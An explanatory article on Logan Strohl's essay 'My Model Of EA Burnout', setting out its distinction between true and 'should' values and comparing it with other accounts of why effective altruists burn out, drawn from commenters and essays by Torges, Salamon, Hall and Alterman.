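# Logan Strohl's "My Model of EA Burnout"

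## Strohl's argument that burnout comes from neglecting one's real values

Logan Strohl published the short essay *My Model Of EA Burnout* on the discussion site LessWrong on 25 January 2023. Strohl argues that effective altruists usually burn out because they spend years serving the values they think they should have and neglecting the ones they do have.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose followers, called effective altruists or EAs, try to find and do whatever helps others most. Comparison is central to it. According to the movement's introduction, *What is effective altruism?*, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. Someone who takes such ratios seriously may soon start comparing careers the same way, and then ways to spend evenings and weekends. EAs use "impact" to mean the amount of good a person's work does.

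Burnout is lasting exhaustion and loss of the ability to work or care, which ordinary rest does not cure. The EA Forum's *Burnout* page attributes the exhaustion to overwork or stress. Stefan Torges (2026), who burned out while working for an EA organisation, describes something stranger than tiredness in *You're not burning out because you're tired*. One day Torges came into the office and tried to start work, but the intention led to no action.

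LessWrong is a community blog whose members try to develop what they call the art of rationality, meaning better habits of thinking and deciding. The EA Forum is the effective altruists' blog and discussion board. It opened in 2014 and has the support of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the forum's *Effective Altruism Forum* page. Many people read both sites.

Strohl writes mostly about self-observation. In a review of their own essay series, *Intro to Naturalism* (2022), they call themself "by passion and profession a rationality developer". Since 2013 they have worked on naturalism, a method for patiently observing one's own experience before theorising about it. The burnout essay is a by-product of that kind of observation. Strohl cites no studies in it and opens by saying that someone else has probably said most of this already.

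### Values as drives to action

In *My Model Of EA Burnout*, values are drives to action, the things that move a person to choose one course over another. This differs from the ordinary sense of values as principles a person would defend in an argument. Someone who values loyalty over honesty will readily lie to help a friend save face, while someone who values both about equally may freeze as they work out what to do. Strohl likes to go hiking with a field kit of watercolours, and feels good about the decision when they make it, during the hike, and in looking back, because the trip satisfies their drives for novelty, growth and beauty. When it rains and they stay in with a film instead of running errands, they are acting on a drive for comfort.

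"True values" is Strohl's term for the drives that move a person to act. "Should values" are the values a person has come to believe they ought to have. On Strohl's definition, a should value is a belief about oneself that can be false, so it need not be a value at all. A person can sincerely say that they value collaboration, and give good reasons for it, without having any drive to collaborate. Any drive that moves a person counts as a true value, whatever its moral worth, so comfort and excitement qualify on the same terms as the wellbeing of others.

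Strohl makes a further assumption in calling values "the engines of motivation". Up to this point, drives only set a direction. Strohl now holds that people fuel these engines by living in ways that satisfy their drives, and that a person whose drives go unsatisfied for long enough loses the power to act. This doesn't follow from the definition. Hunger is a drive too, and an unfed person's desire for food grows for quite some time. The rest of the argument depends on human motivation running down when nothing satisfies it, and Strohl supports this with a metaphor and their own history.

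### From fear to a new way of living

Strohl makes the argument through a first-person, partly autobiographical story about one character. The character has varied drives and no particular plan. Then they learn about global catastrophic risk, the danger that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, perhaps quite soon.

The character is more frightened than they have ever been. They had never before taken seriously the thought that everyone might die, leaving nobody to continue the species or remember that it existed. They also feel their own mortality more strongly than the remnants of a Christian upbringing had previously allowed. The fear focuses their attention on two of their values, the wellbeing of others and their own long life.

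The character then reasons that nothing else they care about can survive the destruction of the species. There will be no beauty or novelty to enjoy, and no friends to be at peace with. Preventing the catastrophe therefore serves every value they have, and they conclude that they need a new strategy for living. Strohl doesn't dispute any of this, and the premise is hard to dispute, since human survival is a condition of nearly everything a person might want. But it doesn't follow that a person can do without the other things in the meantime. The character's reasoning leaves out the possibility that someone may need beauty this month to be any use in preventing a pandemic next year.

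Strohl thinks something similar happens to people who never worry about extinction. Someone who moves from helping at a soup kitchen to working on global poverty or animal welfare also faces much higher stakes, and becomes more afraid of what might be lost.

The character then acquires a new set of values, influenced by two old ones. Their drive for accuracy draws them to the arguments about risk, which they want to get right. Their drive for social harmony matters because they now spend their time among people who think about these risks. Over a couple of years they change their career, friends and hobbies to fit the new values. They give up designing computer games as one of the "Things That Don't Matter", because it takes a lot of time and does not save the world.

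Strohl defines values as whatever moves people, and "should values" don't move them, so something else must have carried the character through two years of upheaval. Those motives included fear, accuracy, social harmony, and the two values under threat. True drives can thus push a person into a way of living that then fails to satisfy most of their drives, and the trouble may take years to show.

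### The two lists

Strohl lists eleven true values for the character, "among others", and seven should values. Comparing the two lists shows how much the new life leaves out.

| True value | Its place among the should values | Did game design serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| The wellbeing of others | The same value | Not mentioned |
| Personal longevity | The same value | Not mentioned |
| Power | Impact | Not mentioned |
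| Social harmony | Collaboration | Not mentioned |
| Accuracy | Empiricism | Not mentioned |
| Novelty | None | Yes |
| Beauty | None | Yes |
| Growth | None | Yes |
| Excitement | None | Yes |
| Abundance | None | Not mentioned |
| Comfort | None | Not mentioned |

Two values appear on both lists. Of the other should values, three have a counterpart that Strohl names, and six have none. The remaining two are calibration (matching one's confidence to how often one is right) and openness. Strohl marks openness as having a counterpart among the true values but doesn't say which.

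Game design served four of the six drives that have no place in the new plan. It was the easiest thing in the character's life to drop on grounds of impact, but dropping it may have removed more of the character's motivation than dropping anything else would have. Because the character now judged things only by impact, they had no way to notice this loss.

The three counterparts don't necessarily make up any of the loss, because Strohl holds that the new values run through the strategy and are "not necessarily plugged into" the old ones. Strohl doesn't work through an example, but suppose the character wants power and takes a research job that makes an engineered pandemic slightly less likely. The impact could be vast on paper, yet the character may never see anything change because of their work, and a drive for power is satisfied by seeing such changes. Similarly, a person who wants social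 harmony might find that good collaboration means giving blunt criticism to near-strangers. In each pair, the should value resembles the true one closely enough for a person to assume the true one is being met.

The same doubt applies to the two values that appear on both lists, though Strohl does not take it that far. The character does care about the wellbeing of others, and their whole career now aims at it, but Strohl doesn't explain why that isn't enough to sustain them. Perhaps two drives out of eleven are too few, or perhaps working against a catastrophe that may never happen does little to satisfy even those two. The difference matters because, if the second explanation is right, an EA who moved to a job with visible beneficiaries might recover without taking up any hobbies.

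### Using a principle and believing that it moves you

Strohl thinks people can act on principles that don't excite them, and calls it crucial that many do. For instance, someone can put effort into calibration without any direct drive to be well calibrated. But Strohl warns against being mistaken about where the motivation comes from.

For example, a person may make a practice of working closely with others because they see that it would help them achieve more of what they care about. They know that collaborating takes energy, which has to come from elsewhere. Another person may mistakenly come to believe that collaboration itself motivates them. They may go to just as many meetings, but they expect the meetings to be rewarding and can't explain why they come home drained. They may well decide that they ought to care more. Strohl calls this mismanagement of "motivational resources", in which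 a person who is wrong about what motivates them keeps putting effort into things that don't restore their motivation.

Strohl doesn't separate the claim that neglecting one's drives leads to burnout from the claim that being mistaken about them does. The two are easy to confuse because the mistake usually causes the neglect, but a person could know that they love designing games and still give it up as a sacrifice. Strohl's opening thesis about neglect implies that this person will burn out too. Strohl's later warning that it is "devastatingly dangerous" to be wrong about what drives us suggests that this person is at least better off than someone who is mistaken, since they can tell when they need to take back some of what they gave up. Strohl never says whether the neglect or the mistake does more damage.

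### How the ability to act gives out

The character's work, friendships and daily habits now all aim at the should values and do almost nothing to satisfy the drives that used to motivate the character, who becomes less and less able to do anything. They panic when they think about work, they are exhausted all the time, and they can't bring themselves to care about excellent opportunities.

The character also cannot act in their free time, even when they are alone and free to do as they like. Strohl's model explains why a free weekend might not help, although it should help at least a little if burnout came only from too much work. The same drives power everything a person does, at work and away from it. The character has already replaced the hobbies and friends that once fed those drives, so they have nothing left to do on a free Saturday that isn't part of the strategy.

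If Strohl is right, a person who works very long hours but keeps up their painting and their old friendships should hold out better than someone who works moderate hours but has cut out everything else. One could check this, but Strohl doesn't state the prediction, and a single invented character can't test it. Strohl believes they have recovered decently from severe burnout themselves, with room for improvement, and warns that recovery takes years and possibly a decade. This gives readers who expect a catastrophe soon a reason to take burnout seriously even by their own priorities, because people who burn out may be unable to do the work for as long as it matters.

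### The limits Strohl sets

Strohl argues that burnout "usually" comes from neglecting one's real values. They allow that some people's true values may match the central EA values exactly, and that this may be why those people are EAs. Such a person could pursue impact all day and still be serving their own values. Strohl thinks such people are uncommon, and that people more often join because their true values partly overlap with the movement's, then "dramatically overestimate" the overlap. Strohl gives no figures for how common this is.

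After publication, Strohl added a note saying that their model is incomplete and that EA burnout probably has other causes, which they understand less well. A reader's comment about people who feel responsible for outcomes they have no power to change prompted the note. Strohl kept the word "usually" in the original claim, so the amended version still attributes most cases to the neglect of true values.

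Strohl's claim is hard to refute because it allows exceptions, and an EA who burned out despite a full and varied life would count as one. To refute it, someone would have to study many burned-out EAs and find that most had been living by their real drives, which would require a way to tell what a person's real drives are.

### Publication and reception

*My Model Of EA Burnout* was popular on LessWrong, where it had 284 points and 50 comments in 2026. The site's editors curated it, which means they selected it for wider attention. The editor who announced this had misgivings, because a piece about effective altruists seemed to belong on the EA Forum and the editor thought it healthy for LessWrong to have an intellectual life that did not depend on EA. They went ahead because many LessWrong contributors, whether or not they belong to the movement, feel pressure to reshape themselves around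 the world's big problems. One reader spent about five minutes in the comments before working out what "EA" stood for, and an editor then spelled out the name in the essay's first paragraph.

LessWrong users also vote each year on which posts have lasted best, about a year after the year being reviewed ends. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025), users nominated 662 of the 6,264 posts written in 2023, and 408 people voted. Strohl's essay came 58th (numbered 57 in a list that starts from zero), a few places short of the 50 posts that the site displays as the year's best. Its only reviewer called the idea of "burnout as shadow values" important to their own understanding of the many EAs and rationalists they work with, but did not think they had first got it from Strohl. This reception is decent evidence that the pattern is familiar to people who know the community, but weaker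 evidence that the pattern causes burnout, since an explanation can be popular because it is comforting.

Strohl did not want to post the essay on the EA Forum, where most of the people it describes would have seen it. When a commenter suggested posting it there, Strohl declined but said they were open to persuasion. They gave three reasons, in language they admitted was metaphorical: piranhas would eat them, the comments would make them want to vanish into the forest and never speak to another human, and it would be better to set the forum on fire than to expose themself to it for a small improvement. This surprised one reader, who had always found LessWrong more frightening and believed that EA Forum readers liked to hear that people should value things other than impact.

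Will Aldred linked to the essay on the EA Forum on 3 February 2023, with Strohl's permission. The link post received about 100 points and two comments. One reader thanked Aldred and said they had really connected with the passage about putting fuel in the tank. The other agreed with parts of the essay but disliked the word "true". This reader pointed out that the word could equally describe the things a person does even though they take more energy, and that doing those things might be better. Calling the values that take less energy "true" already suggests that a person should follow them.

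## Other explanations of why effective altruists burn out

### Responsibility without power

DaystarEld, a LessWrong user, agreed with the essay but thought that neglected values usually lead to burnout in combination with a mismatch between responsibility and power. The more responsible someone feels for an outcome, the more they need to be able to change it, or their efforts will feel pointless. DaystarEld saw this in medicine and crisis work, as well as in ordinary offices and relationships. The comment led Strohl to call their model incomplete.

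EAs are especially vulnerable to burnout because many of them take on heroic responsibility, which means treating an outcome as entirely theirs to secure, whatever their formal role. This can work out well for EAs who find a job that seems to make a real difference, but those who don't still feel responsible for the same enormous problem and may decide that the fault is their own.

DaystarEld also observed that most people work for institutions whose values don't quite match their own, and that those who avoid burnout either pay little attention to the issues or feel they are still making progress on what they care about. This is a problem for Strohl's model, because such a common mismatch can't by itself explain why only some people burn out. Strohl could answer that most workers still have friends and hobbies outside work, whereas the character in *My Model Of EA Burnout* has replaced those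 too.

EA work may give people too little power, whether or not they believe in heroic responsibility. One EA Forum commenter expected a high rate of burnout for years to come because the problems are vast, feedback is scarce, few solutions have a record of working, and managers have little time to comment on people's plans. A LessWrong commenter blamed heavy expectations combined with little power, management or resources, and said some people had counted on a supportive community that wasn't there. Someone replied that they had heard people excuse bad working conditions by saying AI risk is an emergency.

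Strohl agreed that something related to heroic responsibility was almost certainly part of the cause, but remained uneasy. They suspected the account lacked a "gears-level model", one that shows how each part affects the next. They also noticed themself becoming defensive, because they thought there was something good and right about heroic responsibility and feared losing sight of it. They wondered what would happen to them if someone named that good thing precisely while discussing burnout.

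DaystarEld, a self-described "huge proponent" of heroic responsibility, argued that people have more capacity to act than society teaches them to use, and that some of the world's largest problems will go unsolved unless somebody devotes much of their life to them. Most widely admired historical figures did this. Heroic responsibility also gives people power, because someone who regards a problem as theirs will look for solutions that others never consider. But most heroes did not have happy endings, and many more people tried and achieved nothing that anyone remembers. DaystarEld would warn people against taking responsibility for things they feel pressured to value, but never against taking it for things they care about. DaystarEld also said that heroic responsibility is more likely to break people who have not accepted failure as a normal part of learning. Strohl thanked DaystarEld and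 said they were still thinking it over.

That answer explains what is good about heroic responsibility, but it doesn't supply the mechanism Strohl wanted. Some of DaystarEld's account fits Strohl's model, since work that changes nothing visible leaves the character's drive for power unsatisfied. The self-blame is harder to fit, because a person could have picked their cause out of real love for it, kept up their hobbies, and still be worn down by guilt over deaths they can't prevent. DaystarEld's explanation replaces Strohl's for that person and adds to it for most others.

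### A culture that admires important work

DaystarEld took it as given that EAs feel responsible for the world, and a commenter called cata offered a reason why they do. Most EAs, cata argued, come from a Western elite culture that gives prestige to people who are seen doing important work. In that culture, everyone respects a person who says they are devoting their life to the world's biggest problems, but someone who plans to do a bit of EA work, read some books and go climbing will get puzzled looks.

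cata thought EAs let EA define them and supply their social standing, as people in well-paid software jobs do with their work. When cata's first child was due, cata expected to quit such a job after paternity leave and live off savings for a while. Told of this, colleagues on similar salaries predicted that cata would decide to stay, and were surprised when that didn't happen. This explanation of burnout doesn't require a failure of introspection. It implies that burnout should hardly be an issue among EAs from cultures without the pressure to treat work this way.

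That prediction is the most testable claim in the discussion, though nobody there had figures to test it. The anecdote is weaker support because it concerns programmers who couldn't imagine leaving a job, and nobody had told them to save the world. Another reader, who had attended prestigious American universities, found cata's claim surprising. The script they knew encouraged socially valuable careers, but not making a career one's main source of purpose or a great moral duty, and hardly any of their friends outside EA had received that message either. Cata had admitted to being on the edge of the phenomenon and possibly wrong about it.

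Other replies challenged the claim about introspection. One commenter strongly doubted that doing "just the thing people do" is usually anything other than a failure of introspection. The discussion then turned to masking, the effort many autistic people make to pass as normal. A commenter who had learned fairly late in life that they were autistic, and had just read the book *Unmasking Autism*, wrote that people like them become very good at doing whatever people do, often without reflection and with severe harm to themselves.

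This commenter had always believed they deeply valued independence. They could make a bow and hunt rabbits, and when they realised they couldn't butcher a deer, they were upset and promptly learned how. But when the book asked readers to recall five moments when they felt fully alive, the commenter wasn't sure that independence was central to any of theirs. They now suspected that valuing independence was part of the mask, because seeming to need nobody hides a disability well. Their life had improved a great deal as they sought more support. They thought heavily masked people become exhausted because they put all their effort into living as the person they are supposed to be, and that everyone is somewhere on the same continuum.

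They allowed one exception, for a man they had known. He had a wealthy wife and would have preferred not to work, but he kept a job because he thought people would respect him less without one. He knew what he was doing and why, so he wasn't making the mistake they had in mind.

Cata came to think that most people who follow the script are making a mistake, but didn't accept that fixing it takes a lot of introspection. After a workshop around 2014, cata decided to stop trying to be normal, which until then had seemed virtuous. Now cata mostly does whatever comes up in a mental queue of things that seem like a good idea. A commenter asked where the queue came from, and why cata trusted it to reflect true values when people's automatic thoughts can come from "all kinds of messed up places". Cata replied that the queue couldn't be far off, because cata felt happy and fulfilled at the end of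 the day.

Cata's explanation is largely compatible with Strohl's. Strohl's character also picks up "should values" partly from the people around them, through a drive for social harmony, and cata describes a class of people who would pass such values on. The explanations differ over whether the person has misread their own mind. The man with the wealthy wife had not. If many burned-out EAs resemble him, neglect causes their burnout, and mistaken beliefs about oneself matter less than Strohl thinks.

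### Treating one's own wants as the enemy

Some EAs know what they want and resent wanting it. One commenter said that Strohl's description of neglect missed the core of their own problem, which felt more like hostility. While they worked on an EA project, parts of them wanted to play video games, go hiking or find a girlfriend. They thought of these parts as "yapping dogs" that wouldn't shut up, and planned to deal with their complaints after saving the world.

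Neglecting a wish and being hostile to it could have different effects, even when a person gives up the same things. A parent who misses a concert to look after a sick child has neglected a wish for music, but has no quarrel with the wish. The commenter was putting effort into silencing their wishes as well as into the work. They improved by accepting their values, or needs, as facts about themself, like their height. They dropped the idea of moving to the Bay Area to work 80-hour weeks and planned around living near family and controlling their own schedule. Their motivation and productivity rose, and so, they noted with some irony, did the impact they expected to have. Another commenter replied that values do shift, for example through puberty, pregnancy or war, and that "not easily changeable" would be more accurate. The practical point still holds, because a person has to live with a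 want during the years it takes to change.

Someone in the same discussion quoted a passage of fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky about how such hostility begins. In it, a teacher called the Watcher discusses the philosopher Peter Singer's parable of the drowning child, whom a passer-by can save at the cost of ruined clothes. Singer uses it to argue that people in rich countries should give up luxuries to save distant strangers. The Watcher objects that the parable sets a person's selfish and unselfish parts against each other so that one hammers down the other. The pupils' mistake was accepting that one part had to be crushed, when a little thought would have shown them a cheap way to satisfy it too.

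The Watcher also gives a reason why crushing it fails. Something with a utility function, a single scale on which it scores every outcome, might value an apple 1% more than an orange. Offered a million choices between the two, it will take the apple every time. Most people instead have separate parts, and no number of unselfish choices will satisfy the selfish one. If this is right, it supplies what Strohl's account lacks, an explanation of why serving the wellbeing of others all day can't make up for the loss of beauty and novelty.

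### A moral theory in which one value crowds out the rest

The apples matter because EAs often reason as if morality had a single scale. One of Strohl's readers suggested that the trouble might lie in the theory itself, and cited Peter McLaughlin's *Getting on a different train* (2022), which draws on a 1996 article by the economist Tyler Cowen. EAs want things other than utility, meaning wellbeing added up across everyone, to be able to affect what a person ought to do. They also want numbers to count, so that helping a million people matters far more than helping ten. Cowen argues that no theory can deliver both if it has "universal domain", which means that it can rank any options at all.

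Suppose a simple theory scores each option as f(U) + G, where U is total utility, f(U) is the moral weight given to it, and G is the weight of everything else, such as friendship, honesty and art. If f(U) can grow without limit, a large enough advantage in utility will outweigh any advantage in G. If f(U) levels off below some ceiling, G can still matter, but beyond a certain point saving another million lives adds almost nothing to the score. EAs can't accept the ceiling, because scale is one of their main reasons for choosing some causes over others. And U is always enormous when the stakes include everyone who might ever live.

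Someone can escape by giving up universal domain and accepting that some values can't be compared. One proposal was to allow this only at a higher level, where a person weighs several moral theories without knowing which is true. McLaughlin replied that he saw no coherent way to allow incomparable values there while banning them within the theories, and he called the position an unstable halfway house.

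Someone who accepts Cowen's argument and still believes that scale matters can validly conclude that they should give up game design, without being mistaken about what they enjoy. To that extent, the theory competes with Strohl's explanation. But a ranking of options doesn't exhaust anyone, and many EAs who accept that scale matters still watch films. The theory explains why someone might think they must give everything up, but something like Strohl's model, or the Watcher's, is needed to explain why they then burn out.

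In *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* (2022), Tyler Alterman describes trying to live by an article that priced goods in children's lives, at roughly $800 a life. He reckoned that he could raise $800 for charity in the couple of hours it takes to watch a film, and concluded that watching one made him a murderer. He worked 12 to 14 hours a day, weekends included, and gave up making art, his old friends and his hope of becoming a father. He wrote to the article's author asking for a sequel about time. The author also took the arithmetic seriously, but declined, saying that nobody can do effective things all the time without going crazy.

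After a couple of years he began to flag. He decided that rest would help him do more good, so he allowed himself films, poems and dancing. But while he danced he wondered how to dance in a useful way, and at the back of his mind he kept wanting these pleasures to refresh him faster. He ended up feeling worse than when he had gone without them. From 2018 to 2021 he spent most of his time lying on mattresses, and for part of that time he wanted to die. He was afraid of therapy, medication and exercise because, if they worked, he would be obliged to go back to treating himself as an instrument for doing good.

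Alterman's story is only one case, but it counts against the standard advice to rest for the sake of impact. It also adds a cause that Strohl doesn't mention, which is that a person may stay ill partly because recovery means returning to the same demands. It complicates Strohl's contrast between true values and should values, because Alterman's altruism was a true value and still harmed him when he treated everything else as a means to it. When he tried to give up his purpose, he found he couldn't, because wanting to help was as much a part of him as his love of music.

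Alterman blames a philosophical mistake, his assumption that some authority outside himself obliged him to help. When he looked for that authority, he found only his own desire. He reworded Singer's parable to ask whether he would still want to save the child if the universe had already declared him good whatever he did. He would, and 96% of the 697 people who answered a similar question on Twitter said the same, though he grants that the sample was biased. The poll concerns a child close at hand, so it shows little about how much people want to help distant strangers. Replacing duty with desire also doesn't avoid Cowen's argument by itself, because a desire to help that grew in proportion to the number of people in need would overwhelm a person's other desires just as thoroughly. Alterman avoids this problem because his desires work more like the Watcher's parts. He compares them to eating,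 drinking and sleeping, none of which can replace the others.

### Why people don't leave

Alterman stayed on his course for years while it made him miserable. Stefan Torges, who burned out at an EA organisation, asked in February 2026 why people in that position don't quit. His essay had 306 points on the EA Forum, about three times as many as the link to Strohl's. Torges thinks people become drained when work takes more out of them than it gives back in meaning, autonomy, connection and a sense of accomplishment. Some work 70 hours a week without harm, while others are slowly drained by 35. But this deficit alone rarely causes serious burnout, because people who feel bad at work usually try to fix the job and then leave it.

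Some people stay because they have dependents or can't afford to leave. Torges thinks that in EA the obstacle is more often identity. People who believe in heroic responsibility and in maximising impact can always justify staying, since the expected good is so large. Colleagues trying to be kind tell them they are crucial to the mission, and they take this to mean that leaving would be a betrayal. Many joined young, and the movement is their tribe. Torges over-identified with his first EA organisation because the people there were the first to really believe in him.

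Torges thinks a habit of overruling feelings underlies this. For many EAs, the habit began long before they joined, when others rewarded them for being clever or for pushing through. The movement then rewards the same habit. Its members tend to make career decisions with spreadsheets and written arguments, and they learn to distrust feelings because evolution did not equip people to grasp large numbers. Torges's own situation got a little better, then worse, then better again for about two years, and never became so bad that leaving seemed clearly right. One of Strohl's commenters suggested that such workplaces also persist because they filter for people who accept the dysfunction.

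Torges's question exposes a gap in Strohl's model. Fear and a wish for social harmony can lead someone to adopt a new way of living, but it is harder to see why they would keep acting against most of their drives for years afterwards. Strohl could answer that the wish to belong and the wish to matter are drives too, and that staying in the job satisfies them. But then the person is still living by some of their true values, and the problem is how few of those values they satisfy. This also explains why quitting is so hard, since a person who leaves gives up the only satisfactions they have left.

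Torges cites two models that offer another explanation of burnout. Anna Salamon (2024), in *Ayn Rand’s model of “living money”; and an upside of burnout*, treats willpower as a kind of credit. The part of the mind that makes plans in words earns trust from the rest by choosing things that prove nourishing. It may use up willpower on a series of disappointing first dates, then regain more than it used when one leads to a good relationship. Burnout happens when this part goes "credibility-broke" and the rest of the mind no longer follows its suggestions.

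Salamon calls willpower "living" when a person remembers that they are making a bet, and "dead" when they have forgotten and merely do what is supposed to be good. Salamon compares people with dead willpower to characters in Ayn Rand's novels who inherit a fortune and lose it. One inherits a bank and lends out of pity, "to help people", until the bank fails and its depositors lose their savings.

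Cate Hall gives much the same explanation in *Burnout is breaking a sacred pact*, using the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's image of a rational rider on an emotional elephant. The rider gets the elephant to work by promising it rewards. When the rewards repeatedly fail to arrive, the elephant lies down, and shouting at it does no good. Hall notes that some people can cut themselves off from their emotions and do unrewarding work for years before this happens.

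So people can act against their drives for as long as their credit lasts. Torges adds that those who have succeeded by overruling their feelings since childhood start with a lot of credit, which would explain why capable people hold out so long and then stop suddenly. Strohl's character fades gradually, whereas Torges came in one morning and couldn't start work. The credit model also supplies the mechanism that Strohl found missing from DaystarEld's account. A person who works hard on a problem they can't affect never sees a bet succeed, so each month of effort uses up credit and restores none. The model's weakness is that nobody can measure the credit, so however long someone lasts, one can say afterwards that they must have had enough to last that long. Salamon still often uses roughly this model and mentions it in conversation about once a week, but she is dissatisfied with her write-up,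 which she calls "useful but incorrect somehow".

Salamon's credit model differs from Strohl's in that even living willpower can run out if enough good-faith bets go badly, so a person who knows exactly what they value can burn out through bad luck. Hall's history also suggests that self-knowledge and a worthy cause aren't enough. She burned out as a lawyer doing work that seemed not to matter, so she co-founded a pandemic medicine company, where she had a sense of purpose and liked her team, and felt burnout approaching again. She concluded that she needed more control and became chief executive of an organisation whose mission she helped design, but it happened again while she was also writing a book and weekly essays. She had been feeding her elephant public recognition when it wanted rest, and recovered by stopping. Strohl could count rest as part of the drive for comfort, but overwork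 explains the episode at least as well.

Torges doubts that rest is a general cure, because people who could easily take more holidays probably wouldn't be burning out, and those who do rest may recover just enough to go back to the job that drained them. He advises people to ask themselves whether they could leave, even if they don't intend to, and to treat a strong sense that they couldn't as a warning sign. He says anyone who feels indispensable should ask their superiors to plan for their departure. Becca Darr replied that people also trap themselves by seeing only two choices, carrying on as they are or quitting, when they could change one draining part of the job. John Salter, who runs a coaching charity, found an hour of administration as tiring as six hours of anything else, so he hired someone to do it.

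## Whether people can know their real values and live by them

### What Strohl advises

Strohl is reluctant to tell EAs what they should do, because Strohl thinks the movement is already "awfully tangled up about Shoulds", particularly about the opinions of other EAs. *My Model Of EA Burnout* therefore ends with advice to Strohl's own past self. The advice is to find out who you are first. Then, if you want to keep going for a long time, you should build a life in which that person can thrive, and put the surplus toward impact or anything else you like. Strohl sets no minimum for the surplus, so a new parent or someone who is ill might follow the advice faithfully and have nothing left for strangers.

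Strohl also tells EAs to treat instrumental principles, such as collaboration, as means to an end. They should cooperate with allies without letting those allies define them. They can often find a job that is useful and fits their true values well enough. Strohl's game designer, for instance, might build training exercises for people who respond to epidemics, even if a research job seemed better in theory.

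Strohl wants people to act from their true values "ALL of the time", not only when they are too exhausted to go on. But Strohl defines values as whatever moves a person to act, so on a literal reading nobody could do otherwise. The advice makes sense if it means people should know which drives they are acting on and arrange their lives to satisfy them.

Some readers may think they have no time for fiction, rock climbing or a weekend of board games. Strohl answers that they may not have time to skip them. If recovery from burnout takes years, making time for these activities probably does save time overall. But this argument justifies them by their impact. Tyler Alterman allowed himself to dance so that he could do more good, and he ended up wondering how to make his dancing useful. The advice to Strohl's past self avoids this problem because it puts thriving first.

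### Watching one's own experience

Strohl doesn't say in the essay how to find out who you are. Naturalism, Strohl's method of self-observation, is one possibility. According to LessWrong's *Naturalism* page, Strohl organises it around the sentence "Knowing the territory takes patient and direct observation." The territory is the world itself, as opposed to a person's beliefs about it.

A naturalist picks a topic and guesses which everyday experience, if watched closely, would change how they think about it. When Strohl studied courage, they watched fear. Strohl had assumed that courage meant doing things they were afraid of, but came to think it had more to do with where their actions came from and how that related to their values as a whole.

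Students then make a small gesture, such as tapping a leg, each time they notice the experience they have chosen. They write a few words in a log every day and compare what they notice with what they predicted. The programme takes about three months, and Strohl discourages students from hurrying to a conclusion. One woman feared she was a narcissist and wanted a yes or no answer. Strohl advised her to stay uncertain for a while and keep observing.

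An EA could study collaboration in the same way. They might tap their leg whenever they dreaded a meeting or their mood lifted after one, and see which happened more often, rather than ask themselves whether they value collaboration.

A reader who tried the exercise on confusion kept tapping confidently to mark it, then doubting that confusion was what they had felt. They realised that they had partly been using "confusion" for both not knowing something and having a prediction fail. People who can mix those up can presumably also mix up wanting to collaborate and wanting others to think them collaborative. But this is one reader's report, and in *Intro to Naturalism* Strohl declines to give evidence for the method.

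### Invented answers

One commenter on *My Model Of EA Burnout* pointed out that people often have limited access to their true values. Overlooking one or two can cause trouble even when most of a person's life is close to what they value. Looking harder may make things worse, because people can confabulate (sincerely make up an answer) or notice only what supports the answer they already have.

Strohl has described forming beliefs about themself for bad reasons. After a poor mark in their first university logic exam, they cried and thought that they would have to drop the class and couldn't be a philosopher. They now think they drew these conclusions largely to relieve their discomfort.

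Naturalism offers some protection, because a person who taps their leg during a meeting records an event before using it to explain their life. But they still have to choose what to watch for and decide what it means. An EA who has just read Strohl's essay will be looking for a neglected love of beauty, and may think they have found one even if they haven't. They could then take up rock climbing because a popular essay made them think they ought to have hobbies, which would make climbing a new "should" value.

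A person can rely less on introspection by experimenting. For example, they could take up painting again for a few months and see whether they find it easier to start work. cata trusted automatic wishes for a similar reason, because following them led to happiness. The test is weaker for someone who has already burned out, since a few months may show nothing if recovery takes years.

### Values a person would gladly lose

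Even an accurate list of drives may include some that a person doesn't want. Another commenter gave the example of meeting someone and judging them for their clothes. When the commenter notices such a judgement and lets it go, they feel closer to the person they want to be, and don't feel that they are suppressing a part of themself that deserves consideration.

The commenter then imagined two EAs. Alice values creativity and beauty, but suppresses both because she believes she is supposed to care only about impact. She loses much of her old motivation and joy, and burns out. Bob values impact and the wellbeing of others above all else, and when he learns about EA, he notices that many of his habits conflict with those values. He too rebuilds his life around impact, and is more motivated than ever.

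The commenter guessed that many EAs can't tell their core values from their biases. The social and moral pressure to be like Bob is strong, so they tend to mistake real values for biases and try too hard to change themselves. But the commenter also thought change is sometimes right, because some photographers don't really want to be photographers and would feel better spending more time on a cause they believe in.

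Strohl accepts that some people's values match EA's, as Bob's do. But Alice and Bob make the same change when they join, and both may feel inspired. If Anna Salamon is right that people can work on credit, Alice might feel like Bob for years. The commenter knew of no guide that would tell people which of the two they were. Changing one thing at a time would at least limit the damage. If Alice gives up painting and feels worse, she can start again next week, but she can't so easily get back a career and a circle of friends.

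### Whether values can change

It isn't clear whether Bob discovered his values or acquired them. To the commenter who had stopped resenting their own wishes, values seemed as fixed as height, and if they are, Bob must have discovered his. Another commenter replied that war and pregnancy can shift values, and that milder influences presumably can too. This commenter was fairly confident that Strohl doesn't regard values as fixed either.

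If values can change, a should value might become a true one. Greenberg and Ace (2023) say in *Valuism* that this can happen. Someone may be persuaded that something is good without caring about it, and later come to care. Strohl's character may have been partway through such a change when their motivation gave out. Strohl's advice would still be useful to them, because a drive that takes ten years to develop can't sustain anyone in the meantime.

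### An excuse for doing less

The possibility of change also makes it harder to say "I can't do more without burning out", since others could ask whether the speaker has tried to become someone who can. Firinn, a LessWrong writer, explored this in a fictional dialogue, *Would You Work Harder In The Least Convenient Possible World?* (2023), which links to Strohl's essay. In it, a woman who gives 50% of her income to charity challenges a software developer who gives 10% of his. Like Strohl's character, she has given up designing games, but she seems to be thriving.

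The developer says that doing more would burn him out, so he is obliged to do no more than he already does. She finds it suspicious that his duty matches his comfort so closely. If burnout were his real reason, she says, he would have put a lot of work into understanding it. She adds that advice to rest can harm people too, because some of them would feel better if they did more. Then she asks whether he would work harder in the world least convenient for his argument, where the things that keep her going, such as exercise, therapy and hard-working company, would also work for him. He says he just doesn't really want to.

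Many readers disliked the woman, and Firinn replied that she did not speak for the author. One reader said that a world where people could work extremely hard and enjoy it sounded very convenient. Another thought people should be ready to work miserably when circumstances demand it, but that such circumstances are rare and the work should always have a time limit. A third, who had been half burnt out in a policy job, said the dialogue brought back the motivation that had first drawn them to AI safety, and credited this with about a quarter of their productivity over two months. They also said acting out of fear had led them into a cycle of burnout, so the renewed energy may not have lasted.

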